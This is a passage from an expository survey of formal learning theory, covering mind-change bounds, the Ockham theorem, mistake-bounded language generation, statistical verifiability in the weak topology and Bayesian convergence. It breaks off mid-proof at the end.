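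The Solomonoff-Levin method replaces the computable rules with a larger class. If a universal program, which can imitate any other program, receives coin tosses as input, the weight of a sequence is the probability that the output begins with it. A computer can approximate this weight from below by trying more inputs for longer and adding the probability of each one that prints the sequence. Some inputs print a sequence and then nothing more, so the weights of its two continuations may add up to less than its own. Because the class includes rules with such shortfalls, a program can list all its members, and their weighted average also belongs to the class.

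A prediction, however, is a ratio of two weights. The approximations to both weights can only rise, but their ratio can move up or down, so each predicted probability is computable only in the limit. Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate all these predictions from below. If one could, a second program could repeatedly write 1s until the approximated probability of another 1 passed one half, then write a 0. This would produce a computable sequence that the predictor gets wrong infinitely often.

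Putnam's construction also shows that the Solomonoff-Levin method is not the best of all methods computable in the limit. With a halting oracle, the construction defeats any predictor of that kind, and stronger oracles extend the argument up the arithmetical hierarchy. Anyone who uses the method must also decide when to stop improving an approximation and act on it. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes this decision, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's argument defeats. If no program can make it, the method's approximations are not available in any useful sense.

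Carnap's programme also faces a difficulty if the language of its hypotheses includes arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine a framework of Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. The probabilities in this framework are not definable at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy. If they were, arithmetic could define its own truths as the sentences with probability 1, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. So no finite number of nested limits can compute these probabilities. Mercier and colleagues propose a weaker framework that allows probabilities definable in arithmetic, but still not computable ones.

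### Testing a theory without deriving its predictions

Kelly and Schulte proved that if a theory predicts every observation uniquely, and each observation has only finitely many possible values, then a program can test the theory only if a program can derive its predictions. Suppose a program rejects such a theory whenever the data contradict it. To find the prediction for stage *n*, another program lists all data sequences of some length, discards those that the test rejects, and repeats this with longer sequences. Only one infinite data stream passes the test forever, so the surviving sequences eventually agree about stage *n*.

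If an observation can be any natural number, a program can sometimes refute a theory whose predictions it cannot compute. Let T be the theory that observation *x* is 0 if program number *x* never halts, and otherwise the number of steps it takes to halt. No program can compute these predictions, because that would solve the halting problem. But a program can refute T if T is false. If observation *x* is 5,000, it runs program *x* for 5,000 steps and rejects T unless program *x* halts at exactly that step. If the observation is 0, it keeps running program *x* in the background and rejects T if program *x* ever halts. This works because a positive observation gives the number of steps to run, which a bare "yes" would not.

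Kelly and Schulte give a far more extreme example, in which the data stream encodes the answers to questions at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, each answer paired with a number that helps to check it. No finite number of nested limits is enough to compute the theory's predictions, but a program can still refute the theory by checking the entries against one another and against direct computations.

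If observation *x* is 0 and program *x* halts after a million steps, the data contradict T as soon as that observation arrives, but such a test may not reject T until much later. In Kelly and Schulte's example, the test may even need further observations to detect a conflict in those it already has.

No program can avoid the delay and remain reliable. Suppose a program rejected T as soon as the data contradicted it, and never settled on "false" when T was true. One could then compute T's prediction for any stage by searching for a data sequence that runs past that stage and on which the program does not reject T. That sequence would have to agree with T, so its entry at that stage would be the prediction. T's predictions would therefore be computable, which they are not.

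The same argument applies to a Bayesian who updates her probabilities by conditioning on the data, because she must give probability 0 to any hypothesis that the data contradict. If her probabilities are computable, her probability for T cannot tend to 1 on the stream where T is true and to 0 on all the others, although a simple program refutes T. For Kelly and Schulte's theory, this also holds for every Bayesian whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic. They acknowledge that each such Bayesian gives probability 1 to her own success, and leave readers to judge whether that is enough. They also leave open whether any theory of scientific interest behaves like theirs.

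## How many times must an inquirer change the verdict?

A method that decides a hypothesis in the limit may change its verdict any finite number of times before it settles. But for many hypotheses, an inquirer can know in advance the maximum number of changes she will need. The bold ornithologist, for example, will change her answer about the ravens at most once.

Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, counts a mind change whenever a method drops a verdict, either for another verdict or for "no verdict yet". A first verdict does not count. The bound for a hypothesis is the smallest number *n* such that some method always settles on the right verdict with at most *n* mind changes.

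### Verifiable and refutable hypotheses

*Theorem.* A hypothesis is verifiable exactly when some method decides it in the limit by starting with "no" and changing its verdict at most once. It is refutable exactly when some method does so by starting with "yes" and changing its verdict at most once.

If H is verifiable, the inquirer can start with "no" and switch to "yes" when the data entail H. For the converse, suppose a method starts with "no", changes at most once, and always settles on the right verdict. If H is true, the method eventually switches to "yes" and cannot switch back however the data continue. H must then be true on every possible stream that begins with the data seen by that point, so those data entail H, and H is verifiable. The same argument with the verdicts exchanged covers refutable hypotheses.

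### A program with exactly two flaws

Suppose a tester runs a program on one input after another, records each new flaw, and eventually finds every flaw. She can decide whether the program has exactly two flaws with at most two changes of verdict, by answering "no" at first, "yes" when she finds the second flaw, and "no" again if she finds a third.

No method can guarantee fewer than two changes. A demon who controls the evidence can show no flaws until the method answers "no", then show two flaws and no more until it answers "yes", then show a third and wait for "no". The method must eventually give each of these answers, because otherwise the demon would show no further flaws and the method would settle on the wrong verdict. A method that starts with "yes" can be forced into three changes.

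Like "exactly two kinds of particle", "exactly two flaws" combines an open hypothesis with a closed one. In general, suppose a hypothesis combines *m* open or closed sets using "and", "or" and "not". The inquirer can keep a separate verdict on each set, changing each verdict at most once, and work out her overall verdict from these. The overall verdict then changes at most *m* times.

Conversely, every hypothesis with a finite bound is such a combination. Suppose a method starts with "no" and changes its verdict at most *n* times. For each *k* from 1 to *n*, let U*k* be the set of streams on which it changes at least *k* times. Each of these sets is open, because any change happens after a finite stretch of data. The hypothesis is true exactly when the number of changes is odd, so it consists of the streams in U1 but not U2, in U3 but not U4, and so on. The difference hierarchy ranks sets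 by the number of nested open sets needed to build them this way.

The same argument covers Putnam's trial-and-error predicates. A program can decide a property with some fixed number of revisions exactly when the property is a finite Boolean combination of Σ1 properties. For example, a program can decide whether program *p* halts on exactly two inputs by running *p* on more and more inputs and counting how many have halted. This takes up to two revisions.

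*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) applies the same scale to agents instead of hypotheses. Each agent has a "switching tolerance", the number of times she is willing to change her mind. An agent who tolerates one change can investigate whether a program has any flaws, but not whether it has exactly two.

### Hypotheses without a finite bound

Suppose the tester assumes that the program has finitely many flaws and asks whether their number is even. She can decide this in the limit by answering "yes" whenever the number found so far is even and "no" otherwise. But the demon can force any number of changes by adding another flaw each time the method gives the right verdict for the flaws already shown.

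Learning theorists measure some cases that have no finite bound with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω and then ω + 1. The inquirer starts with an ordinal and must lower it each time she changes her mind. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, so she can change her mind only finitely often. Luo and Schulte (2005), in *Mind Change Efficient Learning*, give an example with the bound ω, which can be put in terms of software. A flaw entered a program at some version and has remained in every later one. Reports of flawed versions arrive in any order, and the inquirer always names the earliest version reported so far. Before the first report there is no finite bound, because that report could concern any version. If it concerns version 5, only versions 0 to 4 could still replace it, so she will change her mind at most five times. The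 question of whether the number of flaws is even does not have even an ordinal bound, because the demon can always force another change and her ordinal would have to fall forever.

### Computing the bound

A simple procedure finds the bound for any question:

1. Remove every possible data stream on which the data eventually entail the true answer.
2. Treat the remaining streams as the only possible ones, and repeat.

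If this takes *n* + 1 rounds to remove every stream, the bound is *n*. For "exactly two flaws" there are three rounds, so the bound is two:

| Round | Streams left at the start | Streams removed | Answer the data entail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any number of flaws | three or more flaws | no |
| 2 | at most two flaws | exactly two flaws | yes |
| 3 | at most one flaw | none or one | no |

A stream's rank is the number of rounds it survives. The inquirer looks at the highest-ranked streams that fit the data. If they all have the same answer, she gives it, and otherwise she keeps her previous answer. She changes her mind only when the highest rank has fallen, which can happen at most *n* times. She also settles on the truth, because if the true stream has rank *r*, then after some finite stretch of data every stream of rank *r* or more that still fits has the same answer.

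To force *n* changes, the demon first follows a stream of rank *n* until the method gives the correct answer for it. Since this stream survived *n* rounds, the data so far also fit a stream of rank *n* − 1 or more with a different answer. He switches to that stream, waits for the method to change its answer, and repeats these steps down to rank 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that removes whole answers, each in the first round where some finite stretch of data would entail it. This works when each answer is true on only one stream, but otherwise the resulting bound can be too low. For the question "Are there exactly two flaws?", it removes "no" in the first round and "yes" in the second, which suggests a bound of one.

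### Green and grue emeralds

In Goodman's riddle, let "grue(*t*)" mean green before observation *t* and blue from then on. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue(*t*) for some *t*, and that the inquirer wants to know which. The first blue emerald entails the corresponding grue answer, so the first round removes all the grue streams. The second round removes the one remaining stream, in which all emeralds are green, so the inquirer needs at most one change of verdict.

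An inquirer needs to change her verdict at most once if she answers "all green" until a blue emerald appears. Suppose she instead answers "grue(3)" after one green emerald. If the emeralds stay green, she must eventually switch to "all green" to reach the truth. A blue emerald could then appear and force a second change. Schulte proves that, after any number of green emeralds and no blue ones, a method that is sure to reach the truth with at most one change must either answer "all green" or give no answer.

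The goal of few changes does not determine how many green emeralds the inquirer should see before answering. Schulte adds the goal that no other reliable method should settle at least as early on every stream and earlier on some. Only the rule that answers "all green" from the start meets both goals.

The argument depends on the background assumptions but not on the choice of vocabulary, so it does not favour the word "green" over "grue". Schulte notes that under other assumptions the same goal favours grue. For example, suppose the emeralds are either all green or turn blue at the third observation, after which they may turn green again once. After two green emeralds, the inquirer should answer "grue(3)" or give no answer. If she answers "all green", a blue emerald can force her to change her answer, and a return to green can force a second change.

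### The Ockham theorem

The encyclopedia treats higher-ranked answers as simpler. "All emeralds are green" has rank 1, and each grue answer has rank 0.

*Theorem.* Suppose that each answer is true in only one possible case and that the question has a finite bound. If a method minimises mind changes after every stretch of data, then any answer it gives that fits the data is the uniquely simplest answer that fits them.

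Suppose a method answers A although another answer B fits the data and has the highest remaining rank, *r*. The best bound on further changes is then *r*. But the demon can present data for B until the method switches to B, and then force *r* more changes, for a total of *r* + 1. The method could therefore have done better by waiting.

When two answers are equally simple, the inquirer has to wait. Luo and Schulte show this with patterns, in which *x* stands for any nonempty string. The pattern 1*x* describes all strings that begin with 1 and have at least one more symbol. Angluin devised an algorithm that always names a pattern that fits the strings as tightly as possible:

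| String shown | Patterns that still fit | Angluin's algorithm | Optimal learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1*x*, *x*0, *x* | 1*x* | no answer |
| 00 | *x*0, *x* | *x*0 | *x*0 |
| 11 | *x* | *x* | *x* |

After the first string, 1*x* and *x*0 both have rank 1. Angluin's algorithm picks one of them and changes its mind twice, while the learner who waits changes its mind once.

Schulte also applies the theory to particle physics, where physicists use conservation laws to explain why certain reactions never occur. The optimal method always conjectures the laws that permit every observed reaction and rule out as many others as possible. Each new reaction that contradicts these laws eliminates at least one of them, so with *n* known particles the method changes its conjecture at most *n* times. Its predictions exactly match those of the laws physicists have adopted, such as the conservation of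 electric charge.

### Abandoning the truth

An inquirer makes progress by giving up a refuted answer, but goes backwards by replacing a true answer with a false one. A reliable method that abandons the truth must later return to it, so Genin and Kelly (2015), in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, study methods that never return to an answer after replacing it with an incompatible one.

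If a method converges to the true answer and never returns to an answer it has dropped, it gives only answers that are refutable in light of the data so far. Suppose instead that it answers A although, on some possible stream that fits the data, A is false and the data will never rule it out. On that stream, the method must eventually switch to the true answer, B. But the data still fit A, so they might continue in a way that makes A true. The method would then have to return to A after dropping it.

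This requirement rules out answering "no" to whether all ravens are black when every raven so far has been black. It is more lenient than counting all mind changes in the emerald case, where an inquirer may answer "grue(2)", then "grue(3)", then "all green", because each grue answer she gives up is false.

This refinement also applies to some questions that have no bound on mind changes. If the tester assumes there are finitely many flaws and asks how many, she can always answer with the number she has found so far. She may change her answer any number of times, but she never gives up the true one. More generally, Genin proves that an inquirer can avoid abandoning the truth if she can list the answers so that no answer is simpler than one before it. She then always gives the first answer on the list that the data have not ruled out.

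### Does simplicity depend on the question?

The tester who asks whether the number of flaws is even cannot avoid giving up a true answer. If the program has two flaws, she may answer "yes" before finding any, "no" after the first and "yes" after the second. Her data are the same as when she asks how many flaws there are, and only the question is different.

This suggests an objection to defining simplicity this way. After an inquirer has seen one green emerald, the rule against returning to a rejected answer allows the answer "grue(3)" to the question "which generalisation is true?". But the same rule forbids the answer "no" to the question "are all emeralds green?", although "grue(3)" entails that answer. An inquirer could apparently make a favoured hypothesis permissible by choosing a suitable question.

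Genin replies that one should judge a method by the best that is possible for a given question. On this view, science makes piecemeal progress on particular questions and does not aim at a single theory of everything. This explains why simplicity varies with the question. But it does not help the inquirer choose a question, so the theorems cannot settle a dispute between people asking different ones.

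Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, raises a different objection, that the argument gives no reason for confidence in the simpler theory's claims about the world. This describes the theorems correctly. They show that preferring simple answers avoids unnecessary changes of verdict in the worst case, but not that simple answers are more likely to be true. Someone who must act on "all emeralds are green" today needs a further reason to rely on it.

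The argument also depends on requiring efficiency. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) proves that whenever a learner can eventually stop making prediction errors, a preference order over finite bodies of evidence is enough to achieve this. That order need not track simplicity or minimise revisions.

### Counting mistakes in language generation

Recent work on language generation counts a learner's mistakes instead of its mind changes. A generating algorithm never names a language, so it is natural to count its outputs that lie outside the target language. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) shows that this number can be far smaller than the time of the last mistake. Suppose two possible languages share exactly a million strings. An algorithm that outputs shared strings that have not yet appeared, for as long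 as any remain, makes at most one mistake, but the adversary can delay that mistake until all million have appeared.

For a finite class of *N* languages, they adapt a method that weights the candidates:

1. Give every language the weight 1.
2. Output a new string chosen so that the languages containing it have the greatest possible total weight.
3. When the adversary shows the next string, give weight 0 to every language that lacks it. Double the weight of each other language that lacks the algorithm's output.

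The total weight never rises above *N*. The algorithm could have output the adversary's string, so the languages containing that string had no more total weight than those containing the string it did output. The doubling therefore adds no more weight than step 3 removes. Each mistake doubles the target's weight, so after *m* mistakes that weight is 2^*m*, which is at most *N*. With 1,000 languages, the algorithm makes at most nine mistakes. For every *N* there is a class for which no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than this bound, because the adversary can force a mistake each time it halves the number of remaining candidates.

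For an infinite list of languages, a version with decreasing initial weights makes at most about 3 log₂ *i* + 0.7 mistakes when the target is the *i*th language, or 30 for the 1,000th. With a finite class, one algorithm can achieve both the logarithmic bound on mistakes and the earliest possible guaranteed time for the last mistake. This is not always possible with an infinite list. Kleinberg and colleagues construct one on which any algorithm that guarantees early convergence for every language can be forced to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *i*. The adversary repeatedly exhausts the strings that the remaining candidates share. The algorithm must then either favour the earliest candidate, and make another mistake if the target is a later one, or risk a very late mistake if the target is the earliest.

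## What can random samples verify or refute?

The methods in the last section tracked which answers the data had ruled out, but a random sample usually rules out nothing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a coin with a 90% probability of landing heads can still land tails a million times in a row. Such a coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, so by the definitions used so far, no finite number of tosses could verify or refute a claim such as "the coin is fair". The same would be true of most conclusions scientists draw from drug trials and surveys.

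Popper knew that probabilistic hypotheses were a problem for falsificationism. He thought that physicists could treat one as "practically falsified" only after deciding to regard very improbable events as ruled out, and he saw no principled threshold for "very improbable." *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* instead addresses whether a hypothesis can be falsified at all, and the answer is the same whatever threshold the inquirer chooses.

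### Verifiability in chance

The inquirer's background assumptions are now a set of probability distributions instead of a set of data streams, and a hypothesis is the set of distributions under which it is true. For a coin, each possible bias (its probability of landing heads) gives one distribution. The inquirer assumes that the bias stays the same and that the tosses are independent, so the outcome of one does not affect the probabilities of the others. If two theories predict the same distribution, no sample can distinguish them. This is often a problem for causal theories.

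Genin and Kelly call a hypothesis verifiable in chance if, for every error bound α above 0, there is a method with two properties:

- If the hypothesis is false, the probability that the method answers "true" is at most α at every sample size.
- If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the method answers "true" tends to 1 as the sample grows.

The method may give no verdict. A hypothesis is refutable in chance if its negation is verifiable in chance, and decidable in chance if it is both verifiable and refutable in chance. A single infallible method would satisfy every bound on the chance of error, but verifiability in chance allows a different method for each bound.

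"The bias differs from 1/2" is verifiable in chance. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed frequency of heads in *n* tosses is off by *t* or more is at most 2e^(−2*nt*²). This equals 5% when *t* is about 1.36/√*n*, so an inquirer who accepts a 5% chance of error can answer "biased" when the frequency is at least that far from 1/2, and otherwise give no verdict. The last column shows how often she detects a coin with a bias of 0.51:

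| Tosses | Answer "biased" if the number of heads differs from half by at least | Chance of detecting a bias of 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | under 1% |
| 10,000 | 136 | about 24% |
| 100,000 | 430 | over 99.9% |

Her margin shrinks towards 0, so she eventually detects any bias, however small. But a bias of 0.5001 takes about 10,000 times as many tosses to detect as a bias of 0.51.

The 5% bound applies to each sample size separately. If the inquirer checks a fair coin after every toss, then with probability 1 the frequency will at some point fall outside the margin, and she will answer "biased". Genin and Kelly also consider a stricter requirement, that the chances of error at all sample sizes add up to at most α. They meet it by widening the margin so that the chance of error at sample size *n* is at most 6α/(π²*n*²). These chances add up to at most α, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... equals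 π²/6. For the claim that the bias exceeds 1/2, the margin after 10,000 tosses grows from 0.012 to 0.033, but the inquirer can check as often as she likes. Exactly the same hypotheses are verifiable under both requirements.

### The weak topology

In a sequence of coins with biases 0.5 + 1/2, 0.5 + 1/4, 0.5 + 1/8 and so on, the twentieth has a bias of about 0.500001. The probability of any event in 1,000 tosses of this coin differs by less than 0.001 from its probability with a fair coin, so no method can reliably distinguish the two with 1,000 tosses. For any larger number of tosses, a later coin in the sequence is just as hard to distinguish from a fair one.

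A sequence of distributions converges to a distribution P in the weak topology if the probability of each event tends to its probability under P. (The definition excludes events whose boundary has positive probability under P, but coin tosses have no such events.) As before, a hypothesis is closed if it contains all its limit points, which here are the limits of convergent sequences of its members. Coins converge exactly when their biases do, so an interval of biases without its endpoints is open, and a single bias is closed.

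*Theorem.* Suppose that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose also that every open set of observations can be built from a countable list of basic events, and that an observation has probability 0 of falling on the boundary of any basic event. Then a hypothesis is verifiable in chance exactly when it is open in the weak topology, and refutable in chance exactly when it is closed.

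The second condition ensures that finite-precision measurements are good enough. Coin tosses satisfy it, and so do quantities with a probability density, such as normally distributed heights. The condition could fail if a quantity had a positive probability of being exactly 1/2, since no number of decimal places would show whether the quantity was at least 1/2 or slightly less.

A hypothesis that is verifiable in chance must be open. Suppose instead that H is verifiable but not open. Then H is true of some distribution P that is the limit of distributions on which H is false. At some sample size, a method that verifies H with an error bound of 5% returns "true" with a probability of, say, 90% under P. The probability of this answer is almost the same under distributions close enough to P, and H is false on some of them, so the method breaks its bound. This is why nobody can verify that a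 coin is exactly fair. The argument works for any bound below 100%, so tolerating more errors does not make a hypothesis verifiable if it is not open.

For the converse, Genin and Kelly build every open hypothesis from claims of the form "event B has a probability above *b*", using finite conjunctions and countable disjunctions. The inquirer verifies each claim by checking whether the sample frequency of B exceeds *b* by a sufficient margin. For a disjunction, she allows an error of α/2 for the first claim, α/4 for the second, α/8 for the third and so on, so the total is at most α. Infinite conjunctions may not be verifiable, as with the ravens. For example, she can verify that a fair coin's bias is within 1/*n* of 1/2 for any given *n*, but not for every *n* at once.

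### From one half to the rational numbers

The theorem has a limiting version. A method for verifying H in the limit answers with specific claims that entail H. If H is true, there must be one such claim that the method gives with probability tending to 1. If H is false, the probability that it gives any particular claim must tend to 0. Genin and Kelly prove that such a method exists exactly when H is a countable union of closed sets in the weak topology, and that a question is solvable exactly when each of its answers is such a union. *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing* (Dembo and Peres, 1994) gives an earlier criterion for tests that make only finitely many errors with probability 1.

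| Hypothesis about a coin | Class in the weak topology | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The bias is 3/4, given that it is either 1/4 or 3/4 | clopen | decidable in chance |
| The bias differs from 1/2 | open | verifiable in chance |
| The bias is exactly 1/2 | closed | refutable in chance |
| The bias is at least 0.4 but less than 0.6 | both Σ2 and Π2 | decidable in the limit |
| The bias is a rational number | Σ2 | verifiable in the limit |
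| The bias is an irrational number | Π2 | refutable in the limit |

If a bias of 1/2 means that the frequency of heads tends to 1/2, the third hypothesis is Π3 and cannot be refuted even in the limit. It is easier to assess from random samples because the inquirer assumes that the tosses are independent, which rules out a demon who chooses each toss to mislead her, and because her method may fail on some sequences as long as their total probability is small.

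"The bias is rational" is Σ2 because it is the union of the hypotheses "the bias is 0", "the bias is 1", "the bias is 1/2" and so on, one for each fraction. It is not open, because there are irrational numbers arbitrarily close to every fraction, and it is not closed, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to every irrational number. It may seem that tosses could never bear on this question, since the observed frequency is always a fraction. But Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, described a test that makes only finitely many mistakes with probability 1. It works for every rational bias, and for every irrational one outside a set of total length zero. The inquirer lists the fractions and then, at prescribed times, does the following:

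1. She takes an interval around the observed frequency. It narrows as the tosses accumulate, but slowly enough that, with probability 1, it contains the true bias from some point on.
2. She finds the first fraction on her list that lies in the interval.
3. If its position on the list is within a limit that grows over time, she names that fraction. Otherwise she answers "irrational".

If the bias is the fraction in position 18, the interval eventually contains it and excludes the 17 fractions before it, so the inquirer settles on the right one. The biases within a distance *d* of one of the first *k* fractions have a total length of at most 2*kd*. Cover spaces the checks widely enough that the sum of these lengths over all checks is finite. Every irrational bias outside a set of length zero then comes that close to an early fraction at only finitely many checks, and after the last of these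 the inquirer always answers "irrational". If she checked after every toss, the sum would be infinite and her mistakes might never stop.

Cover also applied the rule to numbers revealed one digit at a time, with a limit of 9^*n* after *n* digits:

| Number | Digits seen | First fraction that fits | Its position | Limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e/10 | .2 | 1/4 | 6 | 9 | rational |
| e/10 | .27182 | 109/401 | 79,911 | 59,049 | irrational |
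| 1/7 | .1 | 1/6 | 13 | 9 | irrational |
| 1/7 | .14285 | 1/7 | 18 | 59,049 | rational |

The first answer is wrong for both numbers, and the second is right.

No test that is eventually right about every fraction can avoid these exceptions. If a coin's bias is a fraction, then at some sample size the test returns "rational" with a probability above 90%, and the same is true for every bias in a small interval around that fraction. This interval contains a smaller one that excludes the first fraction on a list of all fractions. The smaller interval contains another fraction, and at some larger sample size the test again returns "rational" with a probability above 90% for that fraction and every bias near it. Repeating these steps for each fraction on the list gives nested intervals that together exclude every fraction but still have a bias in common. That bias is irrational, yet the test has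 a chance above 90% of returning "rational" at infinitely many sample sizes.

Cover applied the same idea to physical constants. In 1971 Armand Wyler had proposed a formula, a combination of powers of π and a few whole numbers, that matched one of them to one part in a million. Cover's rule of thumb was to accept such a formula only if its position on a list of plausible formulas, multiplied by the experimental error, was much less than 1. He judged that any list drawn up without knowledge of the measured value would have at least a million formulas before Wyler's, so the match was no reason to believe it.

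### Verifying a low failure rate

Suppose a tester runs a program on inputs drawn independently at random from those it will receive in use. The hypothesis "The failure rate is below one in a million" is open, so it is verifiable in chance. If the rate were one in a million or more, the probability of no failures in *n* trials would be at most (1 − 1/1,000,000)^*n*, which falls to 5% at about three million trials. If she decides in advance to run three million trials and sees no failures, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. The 95% describes her procedure, which would wrongly pass a program whose rate is one in a million or more at most one time in twenty.

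A program may fail her test even if its failure rate is low enough. If the rate is one in two million, the chance of three million trials without a failure is only about 22%. She can allow some failures if she runs more trials, about 4.7 million for one failure and 6.3 million for two, but she must also decide in advance how many to allow. To have a 95% chance of passing a program with a rate of one in two million, she needs more than thirty million trials. If the rate is nine in ten million, she needs about a billion. The number of trials needed grows without limit as the true rate approaches one in a million, so no fixed number is enough for every program that meets the standard.

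Starting again after a failure also breaks the bound, because a tester who repeats the three-million-trial test until the program passes will eventually pass any program that sometimes works. She can preserve the bound by dividing her allowance for error among the attempts, for instance 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. This raises the first run to about 3.7 million trials and the second to about 4.4 million.

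The test that Genin and Kelly use in their proof would need about 33 trillion trials without a failure to reach the same conclusion. They chose it because it works for every event and every threshold. The theorem therefore settles whether a hypothesis can be verified, but gives little indication of how many trials that takes.

"The failure rate is at most one in a million" is closed. It is refutable in chance, and seven failures in three million trials would refute it with 95% confidence. It is not verifiable in chance, but only because no test can distinguish a rate of exactly one in a million from slightly higher rates. If the rate is lower, the tests for "below one in a million" also verify this hypothesis. A more important closed hypothesis is "the failure rate is zero". A single failure refutes it with certainty, but no number of successes verifies it, because a small enough positive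 rate makes them almost as probable.

### Dependent trials and changing conditions

These calculations multiply the probabilities of single trials, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the three million trials consist of 1,000 inputs, each run 3,000 times, and the program always behaves the same way on the same input. Then the tester has only 1,000 independent trials. If none fails, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand, a bound 3,000 times weaker than the one she wanted.

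Samples do not always have to be independent. Genin and Kelly mention a comparable criterion by Daniil Ryabko, based on a different topology, for certain dependent processes with finitely many possible outcomes. Some regularity is still necessary, and *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* notes that a method has to succeed only where the background assumptions are true.

The results also apply only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If users' inputs follow a different distribution, the program may fail much more often, and the tester needs a further assumption to bound its failure rate. For example, if no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in the sampled distribution, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate under that distribution.

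The rate may also change over time, perhaps because someone updates a library that the program uses. If the tester allows for a change at any moment, she cannot verify in chance that the rate will always stay below one in a million. For any number of trials, there is a possible program whose rate rises just after the last trial. Until then, its results have the same probabilities as those of a program that never changes, so any method is equally likely to accept either program. Emeralds that turn blue after the last observation pose the same problem.

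### When a larger sample makes the truth less likely

A method can satisfy both requirements of verifiability in chance and still, for a while, become less likely to find the truth as the sample grows. Genin imagines researchers who test a new migraine drug on 100 patients, using a method with a better than 50% chance of detecting that the drug works. They detect the effect. A proposed replication with 150 patients would have only a 40% chance of detecting it, yet would expose more patients to the risk of side effects.

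Standard tests for proportions have this defect, as Chernick and Liu pointed out in 2002. Suppose an inquirer wants to show that a coin favours heads, with at most a 5% chance of error. After each number of tosses, she uses the lowest number of heads that keeps her within this limit:

| Tosses | Heads needed | Chance of error if the coin is fair | Chance of detecting a bias of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
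| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 33% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.6% | 26% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 50% |

A fair coin gives at least five heads in six tosses 11% of the time, so requiring only five heads would be too weak. She has to require six, which makes the test stricter than it was after five tosses.

Genin proves that an inquirer cannot avoid such falls completely if she also wants her chance of error to shrink towards 0. Suppose that with a fair coin she wrongly answers "biased" 4% of the time at one sample size and 1% of the time at a larger one. A coin with a tiny bias behaves almost exactly like a fair one, so she also answers "biased" about 4% and then about 1% of the time when she tests it. Since "biased" is the right answer for that coin, her chance of reaching the truth has fallen.

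But she can make the falls as small as she likes. In *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, Genin proves that for every hypothesis refutable in chance, and every bound above 0, some method meets the earlier requirements and never lets the chance of a correct rejection fall by more than that bound. The method keeps its verdict from an earlier sample size until the sample reaches a size at which the test is good enough again. In the table, the inquirer would ignore the sixth and seventh tosses, so her chance of detecting the bias would stay at 33% until it rose to 50%.

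The same holds for some choices among many theories. Suppose the inquirer can list the theories so that "one of the first *n* is true" is refutable in chance for every *n*. She tests these claims in order and conjectures the *n*th theory for the first *n* whose claim is not rejected. With suitable tests, her chance of conjecturing the true theory tends to 1 as the sample grows and never falls by more than a bound she chooses. This is a statistical counterpart of not abandoning the truth, and Genin proves that any method with this property must prefer simpler theories in a corresponding sense.

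### What a program can learn from samples

Cover's test compares the data with a list of fractions, which a program can do. But Cover noted that if the list contained every number that a program can compute to any desired accuracy, no program could find the first one that fits. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Leshem, 2026) considers programs that may revise their answers as they see more samples. It shows that such a program can learn whether a rational mean has a given property, making only finitely many mistakes with probability 1, exactly when the property is a trial-and-error predicate of the mean's position on the list of fractions.

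For example, call a fraction "special" if the program with the same number as its position on the list eventually halts. After *n* observations, the test uses Cover's method to guess the fraction, then runs the corresponding program for *n* steps, following the trial-and-error method for the halting problem. Both methods settle on the right answer, so the test does too. If the mean is irrational, the test eventually answers "not special", unless the mean belongs to the same set of length zero as in Cover's result.

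If "special" means instead that the program halts on every input, no computable test succeeds for every rational mean. Leshem proves this with data that have no randomness. If every observation equals the fraction *q*, the mean is *q*, so the test must settle on the right answer for *q*. A program could therefore decide by trial and error whether *q* is special, by giving the test the data *q*, *q*, *q*, ... and reporting its answers. But no program can decide by trial and error which programs halt on every input.

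Restricting the data to coin tosses does not help. For a coin with bias *q*, a program can calculate the exact probability that the test answers "special" after *n* tosses. This probability tends to 1 if *q* is special and to 0 if it is not, so a program that answers "yes" whenever it exceeds 1/2 would again decide the question by trial and error.

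## Do Bayesian convergence theorems promise as much?

The last section used probabilities to describe coins and programs. A Bayesian inquirer also uses them for her own degrees of belief. She starts with a prior, which gives every hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. After each observation she conditions on it, discarding the data streams it rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. According to Bayesian convergence theorems, she will reach the truth "with probability one", even about hypotheses that no method decides in the limit. The theorems and the demon argument are both correct, and they don't conflict because they use different standards of success.

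### Two convergence theorems

Let P be her prior, and let P(H | *x*1, ..., *xn*) be her probability for H after the first *n* observations of the stream *x*.

*Theorem.* For every hypothesis H in the Borel hierarchy, P(H | *x*1, ..., *xn*) tends to 1 if H is true on *x* and to 0 if H is false on *x*, except on a set of streams to which P gives probability 0.

Gaifman and Snir proved a version of this in 1982 for hypotheses stated in a formal language, building on work by Joseph Doob. The proof relies on a Bayesian's probabilities behaving like the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets. If she gives H probability 0.3 today, the expected value of her probability for H tomorrow is also 0.3. Such a gambler who starts with one cent has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a dollar.

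Suppose H is "there are only finitely many 1s". The proof then goes as follows:

1. There is a claim E that the first *m* observations settle and that almost always agrees with H. It might be "there are no 1s between observations 1,000 and 1,000,000", with numbers that depend on the prior. Choose E so that the probability that E and H disagree is at most 0.0001.
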